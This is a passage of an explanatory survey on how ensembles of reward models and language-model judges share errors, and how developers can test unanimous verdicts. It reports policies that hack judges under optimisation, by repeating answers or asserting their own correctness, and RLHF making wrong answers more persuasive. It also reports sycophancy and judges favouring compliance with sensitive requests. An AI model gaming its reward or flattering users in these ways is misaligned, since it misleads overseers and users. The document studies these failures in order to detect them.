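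Rank correlation probably also falls because length no longer separates the policy's summaries once almost all of them are long. The reward models then rank them by other features, on which they agree less. All of the models would still score any of these summaries above a good short one. A developer who measured agreement only on the trained policy's own summaries would see the models disagree more and could miss their shared bias towards length.

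Some later methods search for disagreement. Adv-RM, a method from 2025 described in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), trains a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another doesn't. This should be good at exposing errors that only one of the reward models makes. But an answer that both reward models overrate equally causes no disagreement, so the method doesn't train the language model to write it.

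### Four judges and a wrong answer

The clearest recent example of a panel failing under optimisation involves prompted judges, not trained reward models. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that a judge gave to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?"

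At first, with the policy acting as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly as it did in training with the true answers. But when Rentschler and Roberts continued the training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic. They repeated the final answer over and over, or included a claim that the only logical conclusion was that the answer was correct.

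The researchers then replaced the single judge with four: the policy itself and frozen copies of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models. The reward was the average of the log-probabilities that the four judges gave to "Yes". If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%. A wrong answer therefore scored well only if nearly all the judges gave "Yes" a high probability.

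The policy found such answers anyway. The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, but accuracy again collapsed late in training while the panel's reward kept climbing. By then, most of the judges were approving the same empty phrases. Although the judges came from different developers, they apparently shared a tendency to accept solutions that included emphatic claims of correctness.

Giving the judge a few true answers made a big difference. When its prompt included the true answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable over a long training run, and with 1% it fell only slightly. The policy was the only judge in this experiment, and all the overoptimisation experiments here used one small policy and one kind of problem, so these percentages may not carry over to other tasks.

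A stronger judge can also delay or reduce the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions using rewards from a judge that checked each answer against written criteria. A panel of stronger models then checked the judge. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the reward it gave climbed steeply while the panel's levelled off. On the medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew from 39% to 65%, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments. When the larger GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, the two rewards stayed close together, and the panel rejected a steady 15–21% of newly credited criteria in medicine and 19–28% in science.

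Even that close agreement did not prove that the answers had improved. Judges that graded without the written criteria preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The training judge and the panel had used the same criteria, so they shared any gaps in them.

*Checking the Checkers* also describes an experiment that used a separate "gold" judge, kept out of training, to detect exploitation. When the training judge was a model that reasons before grading, the policy learned to write answers that fooled the gold judge too. Its answers won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons on a well-known chatbot test. A judge that isn't used in training can still have the weaknesses that the policy learns to exploit.

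### When averaging helps

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out what an ensemble would do for a policy that RLHF had optimised perfectly. As noted earlier, such a policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ), apart from rescaling, where r is the score and λ is the weight of the KL penalty. If r is the true quality plus an error N, the formula splits into two factors:

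exp(r/λ) = exp(quality/λ) × exp(N/λ).

The second factor is how much damage an error in the reward model does. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely before training, but the reward model overrates one by 2 points. With λ = 1, the trained policy writes the overrated answer e² ≈ 7 times as often as the other. With λ = 0.5, it writes it about 55 times as often, and with λ = 0.2, about 22,000 times.

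Averaging five reward models reduces the effect if only one of them makes the error. The average then overrates the answer by 0.4 points, and with λ = 0.2 the policy writes it 7 times as often, compared with 22,000 times as often under the single reward model. If all five make the error, the ratio is still 22,000.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general version of this. They treat the reward models as independent draws from a distribution, such as all the models that a training procedure might produce with different random seeds. As the ensemble grows, the policy's true quality approaches that of a policy trained on the average of the whole distribution. The gap shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of models. So if the training procedure is right on average, a large enough ensemble removes the harm from errors in the scores.

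If the training procedure is biased, the ensemble converges just as reliably on the biased average. That average includes anything every run inherits from its base model or preference data, so adding runs only reproduces the bias more exactly. This fits the results for Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles, which removed some errors but still favoured answers formatted as lists.

The theorem's bound includes a constant that can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. If scores run from −5 to 5 and λ is 0.5, the constant could be nearly a billion, which would make the guarantee useless for any ensemble of practical size. The proof also applies only to perfect optimisation. In the researchers' experiments, which did not include ensembles, best-of-n selection came close to perfect optimisation, but reinforcement learning fell well short of it.

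### How far can the winner be overrated?

Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on the damage from best-of-n selection, in which a policy generates K answers to a prompt and an ensemble picks the one with the highest average score. That score consists of the answer's quality, an offset that doesn't affect the choice, and the average of the models' remaining errors, z. For an answer chosen at random, z averages zero, but it tends to be positive for the winner because a positive error helps an answer to win.

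The winner's z can't be larger than the largest of the K errors, so it is enough to put a limit on that. Assume that z has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. In symbols, E[exp(tz)] ≤ exp(t²v/2) for every number t, where E means the expected value. Then for any positive t,

exp(t × E[largest z]) ≤ E[exp(t × largest z)] ≤ sum of all K values of E[exp(tz)] ≤ K × exp(t²v/2).

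The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. The second holds because the largest term is one of the K terms in the sum, and none of them is negative. The third is the assumption about the tails. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[largest z] ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2.

This is true for every positive t, so we can pick the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is t = √(2 log K / v). The two terms are then equal, and they add up to

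expected overstatement, apart from the offset ≤ √(2v log K).

The derivation doesn't require the K errors to be independent of one another. A similar argument gives a limit, twice as large, on how much worse the winner is, on average, than the best of the K answers.

The correlation between the models' errors affects v. For four models whose errors have variance 1 and pairwise correlation r, the average error has variance (1 + 3r)/4, as in the formula for the effective number of votes. If the models have the same offsets, their expected disagreement, by the same measure as before, is ¾ × (1 − r). With K = 32, log K is 3.47.

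| Correlation between errors | Variance v | Expected disagreement | Limit on overstatement | Average overstatement in a normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.32 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 2.08 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 2.53 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.63 | 1.46 |

The values in the last column hold if errors and true quality are normally distributed and quality has a variance of 1. From the top row to the bottom, disagreement falls to zero while the error that a search can exploit grows. A developer who took low disagreement as a sign of safety would choose the ensemble in the bottom row, which is no better than a single model.

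Adding models helps only up to a point. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited ensemble would have a limit of 1.86, compared with 1.32 for four independent models.

In the normal model, the ensemble also disagrees no more about the winner, on average, than about a random answer. The models' average error is statistically independent of the differences between them, so selecting for a high average score doesn't systematically change those differences. With a correlation of 0.5, the four models would overrate the winner by about 1 point, with no increase in their average disagreement.

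Afrin and Shihab looked for the same pattern in trained reward models. They had two small language models write 32 answers per prompt and measured quality with a reward model from another family. They compared one DeBERTa reward model with an ensemble of four, built on DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral. The four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. Even so, using the ensemble instead of the single model reduced the overstatement of the winning answer's quality from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other.

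The ensemble reduced exaggerated scores more than it improved the choice of answers. The average gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best available one fell from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. These comparisons are only suggestive, because they involve a single panel of each size and because noise in the reward model that measured quality would look like an error shared by all four.

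The limit also depends on the assumption about the tails. In the example where a trick adds 20 points to one answer in 1,000, the shared error has a variance of 0.4. Putting v = 0.4 into the formula for a search through 1,000 answers gives a limit of 2.35, but the average shared error in the winning answer is more than 12, because that answer contains the trick 63% of the time. For the limit to hold here, v would have to be far bigger than the variance. A developer can't estimate even the variance from the models' scores alone, because a shared error doesn't make the scores differ from each other.

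Reinforcement learning makes the assumption even harder to meet. Afrin and Shihab extend their result to searches in which each new answer depends on the scores of earlier ones, but only if the errors on new answers still average zero, with equally light tails, given everything that has happened so far. A policy that has learned to produce answers the reward models overrate breaks this condition, because the errors on its next answers will tend to be positive instead of averaging zero.

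## What if people disagree, or share a bias themselves?

Most of the calculations so far assume that one answer in each pair is truly better and that human labels favour it, apart from some noise. But people often want different things from an answer, and sometimes most of them make the same mistake. In either case, reward models can agree with one another and with the labels and still mislead a developer.

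### A majority that cares only a little

Suppose answer A is worth 1 unit more than answer B to 60% of people, and B is worth 5 units more than A to the other 40%. Averaged over everyone, B is better by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units.

If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and people always choose the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons. A reward model that fits the Bradley-Terry formula to enough of these comparisons scores A higher than B by log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41 points. So does every other reward model trained on labels from the same population, whatever its base model. The models correctly identify which answer the majority prefers, but their agreement doesn't show how strongly people feel or what the minority loses.

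Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. If A is worth 5 units more to the first group and B is worth 1 unit more to the second, A is better on average. If those amounts are swapped, B is better on average, but the labels stay the same because they record only which answer each person prefers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit, even with unlimited data.

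Strength of feeling can show up in the labels if people choose less consistently when they care less. If each person's choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the 60% who prefer A would pick it only 73% of the time, while the 40% who prefer B would pick it more than 99% of the time. B would then win 56% of comparisons, and the reward models would favour it. But a developer can't count on this, because people can be certain about a preference that hardly matters to them.

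### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions and learns from their feedback. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This is slightly better for most users but much worse for those who need the money.

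They also prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such a mixture of preferences ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the share of people who prefer an answer to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. With only two answers, the majority's choice has the higher Borda count, but adding a third can put the other answer ahead.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

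| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Of three answers, A beats both B and C by a clear majority, but B has the highest Borda count. If all three pairs are equally common in the training data, the fitted model scores B about 0.31 points above A. It forecasts that B will beat A 58% of the time, when B actually wins 40%. Reward models trained on this data would all score B highest, but they would all score A highest if C were left out, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

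The theorem assumes that every pair is compared equally often and that the model can give each answer any score. Real preference datasets often have only one pair per prompt, so reward models have to generalise from other prompts. The Borda count is therefore only a rough guide to what they learn.

The Borda count partly reflects how strong people's preferences are. In the example, the 40% put C between B and A, which suggests that they strongly dislike A. But the count uses only an answer's position among the alternatives, so it tends to give too little weight to extreme benefits and harms. That is bad for the students who need grants. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

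If people's departures from the average benefit are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the reward model still ranks answers by average benefit. Ordinary noise in people's judgements can fit this description, but advice about grants does not, because its value varies far more from person to person than the value of most other advice.

### Predicting a range of scores

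As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. One version predicts an average and a variance, and another assigns a probability to each of several possible scores. A wide distribution is a warning that the answer's value depends on information the model doesn't have.

The width of the predicted distribution differs from the spread of scores in an ensemble. Ensemble members differ because of random details in training or limited data, and with enough data they can all settle on the same score for an answer that divides people. The predicted distribution for such an answer should stay wide however much data there is.

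To test the idea, the researchers used Anthropic's preference data, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They then gave the reward models pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. One reply in each pair was safe and the other harmful. The table shows results for the version that assigns probabilities to several scores.

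| Reward model | Labels used in training | Preferred the harmful reply | Matched people's choice of the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution, so an answer does well only if it scores well in almost every context. Harmful replies that please one group of annotators but appal the other therefore score badly. The improvement came from using this cautious score, since the distribution's average ranked the harmful reply higher more often than the ordinary model did.

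The distributions also showed that the data mixed two standards. In the version that predicts an average and a variance, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from helpfulness labels, 77% when it learned only from harmlessness labels, and only 53% when it learned from both.

However, predicting a distribution doesn't remove the limits of comparisons. A 60% win rate is equally consistent with a small difference in average score and a narrow spread, or a large difference and a wide spread. Using a cautious score is also a value judgement, because it protects people from answers they would hate but loses answers that many others would love.

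### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures how often annotators disagree, using individual labels from two preference datasets that had previously been published only with combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators preferred different answers on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where every annotator had only a slight preference or none.

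The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the answer should be | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| An ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in poems and stories | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
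| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

In MultiPref, annotators often disagreed about when and how a chatbot should refuse a request. More careful annotators would still have most of these disagreements. For example, annotators as a group tend to favour longer answers, but length was also the most common source of disagreement. If several reward models score a long answer higher, they may have learned what most people like, even though many people may prefer the short one.

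In principle, a reward model's margin should show how much people disagree. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, the margin should be 0.41 points, and if everyone agrees, it should be much larger. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two reward models built on Llama 3 8B, one trained on the majority label for each pair and the other on every annotator's label. The first two rows of the next table give the average win probability that each model assigned to its preferred answer in MultiPref. The last row shows how often a prompted judge named a winner instead of calling a tie.

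| | Annotators agree | Most call it a tie | Annotators disagree | Annotators disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, majority labels | 79% | 66% | 80% | 82% |
| Reward model, every label | 67% | 58% | 66% | 69% |
| Judge names a winner | 73% | 43% | 74% | 76% |

Training on every label made the reward model less confident about all pairs, but no better at distinguishing disputed pairs from agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, the reward models were somewhat less confident about disputed pairs, and so was the judge, except on the strongly disputed ones. A likely reason is that a model has to predict from the text alone whether people will disagree about a pair, and two answers of very different length or style look very different to the model whether or not people agree about them.

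A small margin is therefore a poor sign of dispute. When Zhang and colleagues used the margins of ordinary reward models to tell strongly disputed pairs from agreed ones, the disputed pair had the smaller margin only 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Their version of the distribution method, trained on ties and on whether annotators' preferences were slight or strong, ranked the pairs correctly 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting people's choices. The version from Siththaranjan and colleagues, which uses only the winner of each comparison, ranked them correctly 55% and 57% of the time and was much less accurate at predicting choices.

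Judges can also consistently favor one side in disputes. On disputed pairs where one answer complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. A panel of judges with this leaning would often be unanimous on a question that divides people.

### Questions with many good answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected more labels per pair for *Artificial Hivemind* than either of those datasets has. They took 50 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, such as a request for a motto, and chose ten pairs of answers for each. Twenty-five people compared the answers in every pair. The researchers checked how closely the score differences of six leading reward models and the ratings of several judges followed the average human preference.

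The table gives rank correlations for four of the reward models and for GPT-4o as a judge. The last two columns cover the 65% of pairs that people most often rated as similar in quality and the 65% on which they disagreed most.

| | All pairs | Similar quality | Most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Nemotron 70B | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
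| Skywork Gemma 27B, version 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models and judges match human ratings poorly where people differ. Part of the drop in correlation may be a statistical effect, because the average human preference on disputed pairs is usually close to neutral, which leaves less variation for a model to follow. If the human averages varied half as much as in the full set, a correlation of 0.40 would fall to about 0.21 even for a model that tracked people just as well as before.

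The low correlations in the first column don't have this problem. Five of the six reward models scored 0.25 or less on the full set of pairs, although all six ranked near the top of RewardBench. The researchers also tried 56 ordinary language models, scoring each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, and these reached 0.31 to 0.46. Reward models that do well on pairs with a clear winner can evidently be poor at choosing between two decent mottos. If they agree on such a choice, they may share a habit that has little to do with what people like.

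### Mistakes that most people make

Disagreement among annotators is visible in their individual labels, but a bias that most of them share is not, because the majority label contains it.

Several experiments have found biases that people share. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed Anthropic's preference data and found that annotators were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. They also had people compare truthful corrections of common misconceptions with well-written answers that agreed with the misconception. People sometimes preferred the false answer, and a reward model sometimes scored it higher.

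Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo tested the effect of tone in the same year. They had language models write answers that were more or less assertive and asked annotators to mark the errors. Assertiveness made annotators underestimate how many factual errors an answer contained. This bias could help explain why all five reward models in *One Bias After Another* preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with an admission of doubt.

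Training can make the problem worse. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge whether a language model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems.

The usual checks can miss a bias that annotators share, as an invented example shows. In each pair of answers, one is confident and wrong and the other is hesitant and right. When hurried, 65% of annotators choose the confident answer, but only 20% would if they had time to look up the facts. Two reward models trained on the hurried labels always pick the confident answer. They agree on every pair and match 65% of new labels from hurried annotators, which is the best any model could do. A reward model that always picked the correct answer would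 match only 35% and look defective.

Collecting more labels of the same kind adds to the false confidence. If 25 hurried annotators judge each pair independently, their majority picks the wrong answer about 94% of the time.

For the same reason, studies that treat the majority label as the truth can't detect a bias that most people share. Kohli calculated the effective number of independent votes for human annotators and for the nine language-model judges. Across three datasets, it was 4.0 to 5.8 for the people and 2.2 to 2.5 for the judges, so people's errors seem to overlap less than the judges' do. But an answer counts as an error only if it differs from the most common human answer, so a mistake made by most of the annotators would count as correct.

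It can also be hard to tell whether a habit began with models or with people. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Language models may be unusually narrow, or they may be faithfully copying people, who have used the image since antiquity. (The paper disputes the claim by Jiang and colleagues that different models have converged on the same ideas, but not their comparison with human ratings.) Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect metaphors from people, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. If annotators also let language models choose their labels, "human" preference data could pass on the models' biases.

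### Are people's choices the best standard available?

One response is that a reward model should predict what people choose, and that nobody is entitled to overrule them. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behaviour on what people buy instead of on unobservable satisfaction. Anyone can record and check choices. What people would want on reflection is hypothetical, and a developer who claims to know it may be substituting their own taste. Someone who prefers a warm, wordy answer to a terse one may have good reasons that a researcher would dismiss as bias.

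Reflection can also introduce bias. A person who has to justify a choice may favour the answer that is easiest to defend, such as the one with more facts, over the one they would have found more useful. The researcher also decides which facts to show people and how long they get to think.

This argument is strongest for matters of taste and when people choose for themselves. Annotators are usually paid to label answers to other people's questions, and they aren't affected if the advice is wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who understand how the reward model combines labels may have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence it. Some choices are also mistakes by the annotators' own standards, such as picking the wrong date for the fall of the Berlin Wall, and correcting these doesn't impose a foreign value on them.

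An experiment could show whether reflection changes people's choices in a particular kind of comparison. Researchers would randomly assign people to judge the same pairs of answers quickly, with plenty of time, or with plenty of time and a search engine. The group with time but no search engine would separate the effect of thinking from the effect of new information. If the slower groups' choices were only more consistent, the quick labels would be noisy but unbiased. If the slower groups chose confident or flattering answers less often, the quick labels would share a bias.

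People would also need to stand by their changed verdicts. The researchers could show participants both their verdicts a week later, without marking which came first, and ask which one a chatbot should learn from. If most people chose the careful verdict, it would be hard to argue that the hurried one was their real preference. If they were evenly divided, the developer would have little reason to prefer the careful verdicts.

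The evidence so far is mixed. Skywork's annotators produced more useful labels when they could look things up, but the doctoral students who rechecked RewardBench items upheld nearly all of the original labels. That second result may not apply to the quick judgements that make up much of the preference data used in training, because RewardBench is a curated test in which one answer is usually meant to be clearly better.

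## How can a particular agreement be tested?

When several reward models prefer the same answer, their scores alone can't show whether that preference is right, because an error they all share would also make them agree. A useful test needs other information, such as how the models score an edited version of the answer, how they were trained, or how a careful person judges the answer. Edited answers take the least effort to obtain, and careful human judgments take the most.

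### Changing the answers

In the Berlin Wall example, suppose every model prefers the four padded paragraphs with the wrong year, 1990, to the bare answer "1989". The developer can swap the two years and score the answers again. If the models still choose the padded answer, they are rewarding the padding. If they all switch to the bare "1990", they share a factual error. The test works because the developer knows which answer became correct, which the original scores could not show.

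If the cue is known, a developer could reverse it and throw out the unanimous verdicts that reverse with it. In the shared-cue example with nine models, if the developer could do this on every item, the remaining unanimous verdicts would be right 99.95% of the time, up from 72.6% before any were thrown out.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a set of such tests for language-model judges. Changing an answer's layout, wording, or length while keeping its content should not affect the judge's score, but reversing its meaning should change the verdict. The reversal test is a necessary control, because a model that ignored the answer would pass all the others.

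Changing only one feature of an answer is difficult. If a language model lengthens an answer that a person wrote, it may also fix the spelling, and the reward models may respond to that. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. A language model lengthens the answer, then shortens the result, and the reward model compares the two rewritten versions, so incidental changes that both rewrites make should cancel out. Adding the second rewrite significantly changed the estimated effects of length and of positive sentiment on reward models' scores.

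*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used this method, with human votes as a baseline. A judge's preference for a feature is not evidence of an error if people share that preference. People chose the flattering version of an answer about half the time, while three judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. A unanimous vote by those judges for a flattering answer would therefore be suspect.

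The developer also needs to compare the models item by item. For each of many prompts, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sampled 64 answers that agreed with a user's mistaken view and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and models with different architectures had similar rates. But two models that each favour the agreeing answers on 35% of prompts could do so on exactly the same prompts, or they could both do so on only about 12% of all prompts if their errors are independent.

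With access to a reward model's weights, a developer can edit the model instead of the answer. *One Bias After Another* took the average internal representation of long answers, subtracted the average for short ones, and removed the resulting direction before the model scored an answer. In the DeBERTa-based reward model, this cut the rank correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five reward models fell by less than a point. A developer could score a pair of answers with and without the length direction and see whether the higher-scoring answer changes. The method failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

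Biases can also be hard to separate. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which a policy trained to exploit either a length bias or a sycophancy bias also learned to exploit the other. Longer answers can contain more useful information, in which case a higher score is correct. Rewriting can only test features that someone thought of. If five models choose the same answer in every version, the developer has ruled out length, layout and flattery as the reason, but the models could still share a bias nobody has identified.

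### Comparing the models' origins

For each model, the developer can look up the base model, the preference data, and who or what supplied the labels. Anything all the models share could explain their agreement.

A developer can train four reward models, one for each combination of two base models (such as Llama and Gemma) and two preference datasets. Comparing these four is more informative than comparing an arbitrary mix of models. If the two Llama-based models prefer one answer and the two Gemma-based models prefer the other, the difference probably comes from the base model. If the preference changes with the dataset instead, the difference probably comes from the data. If all four agree, a quirk of one base model or one dataset doesn't explain the agreement, but something common to both base models or both datasets still could.

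Company names are a poor substitute for this information because language models often learn from other models' outputs, and developers don't always disclose it. Rao and Callison-Burch tested sending a judge's uncertain verdicts to a second judge of a different design. Even with ideal rules for when to ask the second judge, this improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. Switching to a more powerful model from the same company didn't solve the problem, because it repeated the same errors.

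### Auditing shared failures

Where some questions have checkable answers, a developer can also measure whether two models fail on the same questions too often. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose two statistics for this in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* and apply them to 18 language models from six families.

Their Behavioral Entanglement Index, or BEI, allows for the fact that any two models will both fail on hard questions. For each pair of models, a question's difficulty d is the share of the other 16 models that get it wrong. A regression then estimates each model's chance of failing at that difficulty, p₁ and p₂. If the two models fail independently once we know the difficulty, they both fail with probability p₁p₂. The index is

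BEI = average over questions of (1 − d) × (F − p₁p₂),

where F is 1 if both models fail and 0 otherwise. The factor 1 − d gives easy questions more weight. If 10% of the other models fail a question and the two models each had a 10% chance of failing it, a joint failure contributes 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89 before averaging. If all those figures are 90%, it contributes only 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.02.

Cumulative Information Gain (CIG) measures whether two models that both answer a question wrong choose the same wrong option. Kuai and colleagues estimate the chance of a match, c, from the wrong options that other models picked. Each question both models get wrong contributes −log c × (M − c), where M is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and CIG is the total divided by the number of questions. If nine wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, c is 1/9 and a match contributes 1.95. If one option accounts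 for 90% of wrong answers, a match contributes about 0.04.

To decide whether a value is too large to be due to chance, the researchers simulate many sets of results in which the two models fail independently, and count how often the simulated value is as large as the real one. They then correct for having tested many pairs. Their audit found links within families, such as among the Llama models, and between families, including among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

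They then had three of the models judge the others' answers to 1,000 different questions. When a judge approved an answer, it was less likely to be correct if the judge and the answering model shared more failures. This shortfall had a rank correlation of 0.51 with BEI and 0.52 with CIG. An ordinary correlation between the models' errors barely predicted it, at 0.06. On a set of mathematics problems, the correlations were 0.44 for BEI and 0.46 for CIG, but the BEI result depended heavily on the weighting. It fell to 0.28 with (1 − d) squared and to 0.03 with no weighting.

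Part of this association may have a simpler cause. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, regardless of which model wrote them. Its approvals are correct 92% of the time for a model that is right on 80% of questions, but only 75% of the time for one that is right on half. A judge's approvals are therefore less reliable for a weaker model, even if the judge is no more likely to approve that model's errors than another's.

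The statistics also did little to improve a panel's verdicts. A majority vote of the three judges was right 84.7% of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and adding the audit's results raised it only to 88.2%.

The audit has a bigger gap for a developer worried about unanimous errors, because BEI gives them no weight. If all the other models fail a question, d is 1 and the question doesn't count. CIG can't help when there are only two possible answers, because two wrong models must pick the same one. A match is then certain, so c is 1 and log c is 0. Kuai and colleagues also note that their audit covers only pairs of models and can't identify the cause of a link. It can show that two models are a bad choice for checking each other, but not that a whole panel is safe.

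### Checking a sample of unanimous verdicts

The most direct test is to sample unanimous verdicts at random and have careful people or an automatic check decide whether they are right. This requires no assumptions about the models' errors.

The required number is modest. If n verdicts come from a large collection in which a share p are wrong, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

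If 9% of the verdicts are wrong, close to the 9.1% that Kohli measured for nine judges, a sample of 350 estimates the error rate with a margin of 3 percentage points. Detecting that there is a problem takes far fewer verdicts, because a sample of 50 has a 99% chance of containing at least one error.

If the sample contains no errors, the developer can still put an upper limit on the error rate. When 1% of verdicts are wrong, the probability that 300 random verdicts are all correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if 300 checks find no errors, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. With no errors in 100 checks, the limit is about 3%, and with none in 1,000, it is about 0.3%.

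The checkers' error rate must be lower than the panel error rate they are trying to measure. If they are wrong on a random 5% of items, they will contradict the panel on about 6% even when only 1% of its verdicts are wrong. If they share the panel's bias, they will uphold its errors. Hurried annotators may also overrate confident answers, so they are a bad choice for testing whether reward models do.

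A developer may also stop checking as soon as the results look good. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 human audits of up to 3,000 items each and recalculated the usual 95% interval after every item. The interval contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of the audits. They offer wider intervals that remain valid however often people look, and these contained the true value at every look in 99.5% of the simulated audits. Fixing the sample size in advance also avoids the problem.

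A low average error rate can hide a serious weakness. If 5% of the unanimous verdicts favour an answer with a particular kind of padding, and 20% of those verdicts are wrong, they add only 1 percentage point to the overall error rate. But best-of-n selection or RLHF could make such answers much more common.

### Sampling the answers that win

The sample therefore has to come from the answers the developer will use. If one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that fools every reward model, a sample of 300 ordinary answers will probably miss it, but about 19 of 300 best-of-64 winners will contain it. After RLHF, the developer needs a new sample because the new policy writes different answers.

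Ameur and colleagues show how an error rate from one set of answers can mislead on another. Their subject is judges that decide whether AI agents completed a task. Researchers often measure how many successes a judge recognises (s) and how many failures it recognises (t), then use the two figures to correct its approval rate for every agent:

corrected success rate = (approval rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

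Suppose the judge recognises 86% of successes and 90% of failures in the calibration sample. A new agent succeeds half the time but takes many more steps, and the judge recognises only 40% of its successes, though still 90% of its failures. The judge therefore approves 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 25% of its attempts. From this, the formula estimates a success rate of 20%, when the real rate is 50%. Collecting more calibration data from the original agents would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

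In a partly simulated test with four agents, this kind of correction was off by as much as 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 tries. When people checked a random sample of each agent's own attempts, each agent's average error stayed below 0.3 points. Adjusting for the length and type of each attempt helped less. In another simulation, with 4,800 calibration labels, the typical error was still 7.7 points, compared with about 2 points when people labelled a random 12% of the new attempts.

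Agreement measured across many prompts can also overstate how well a judge selects among answers to one prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but picking the answer it scored highest for each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

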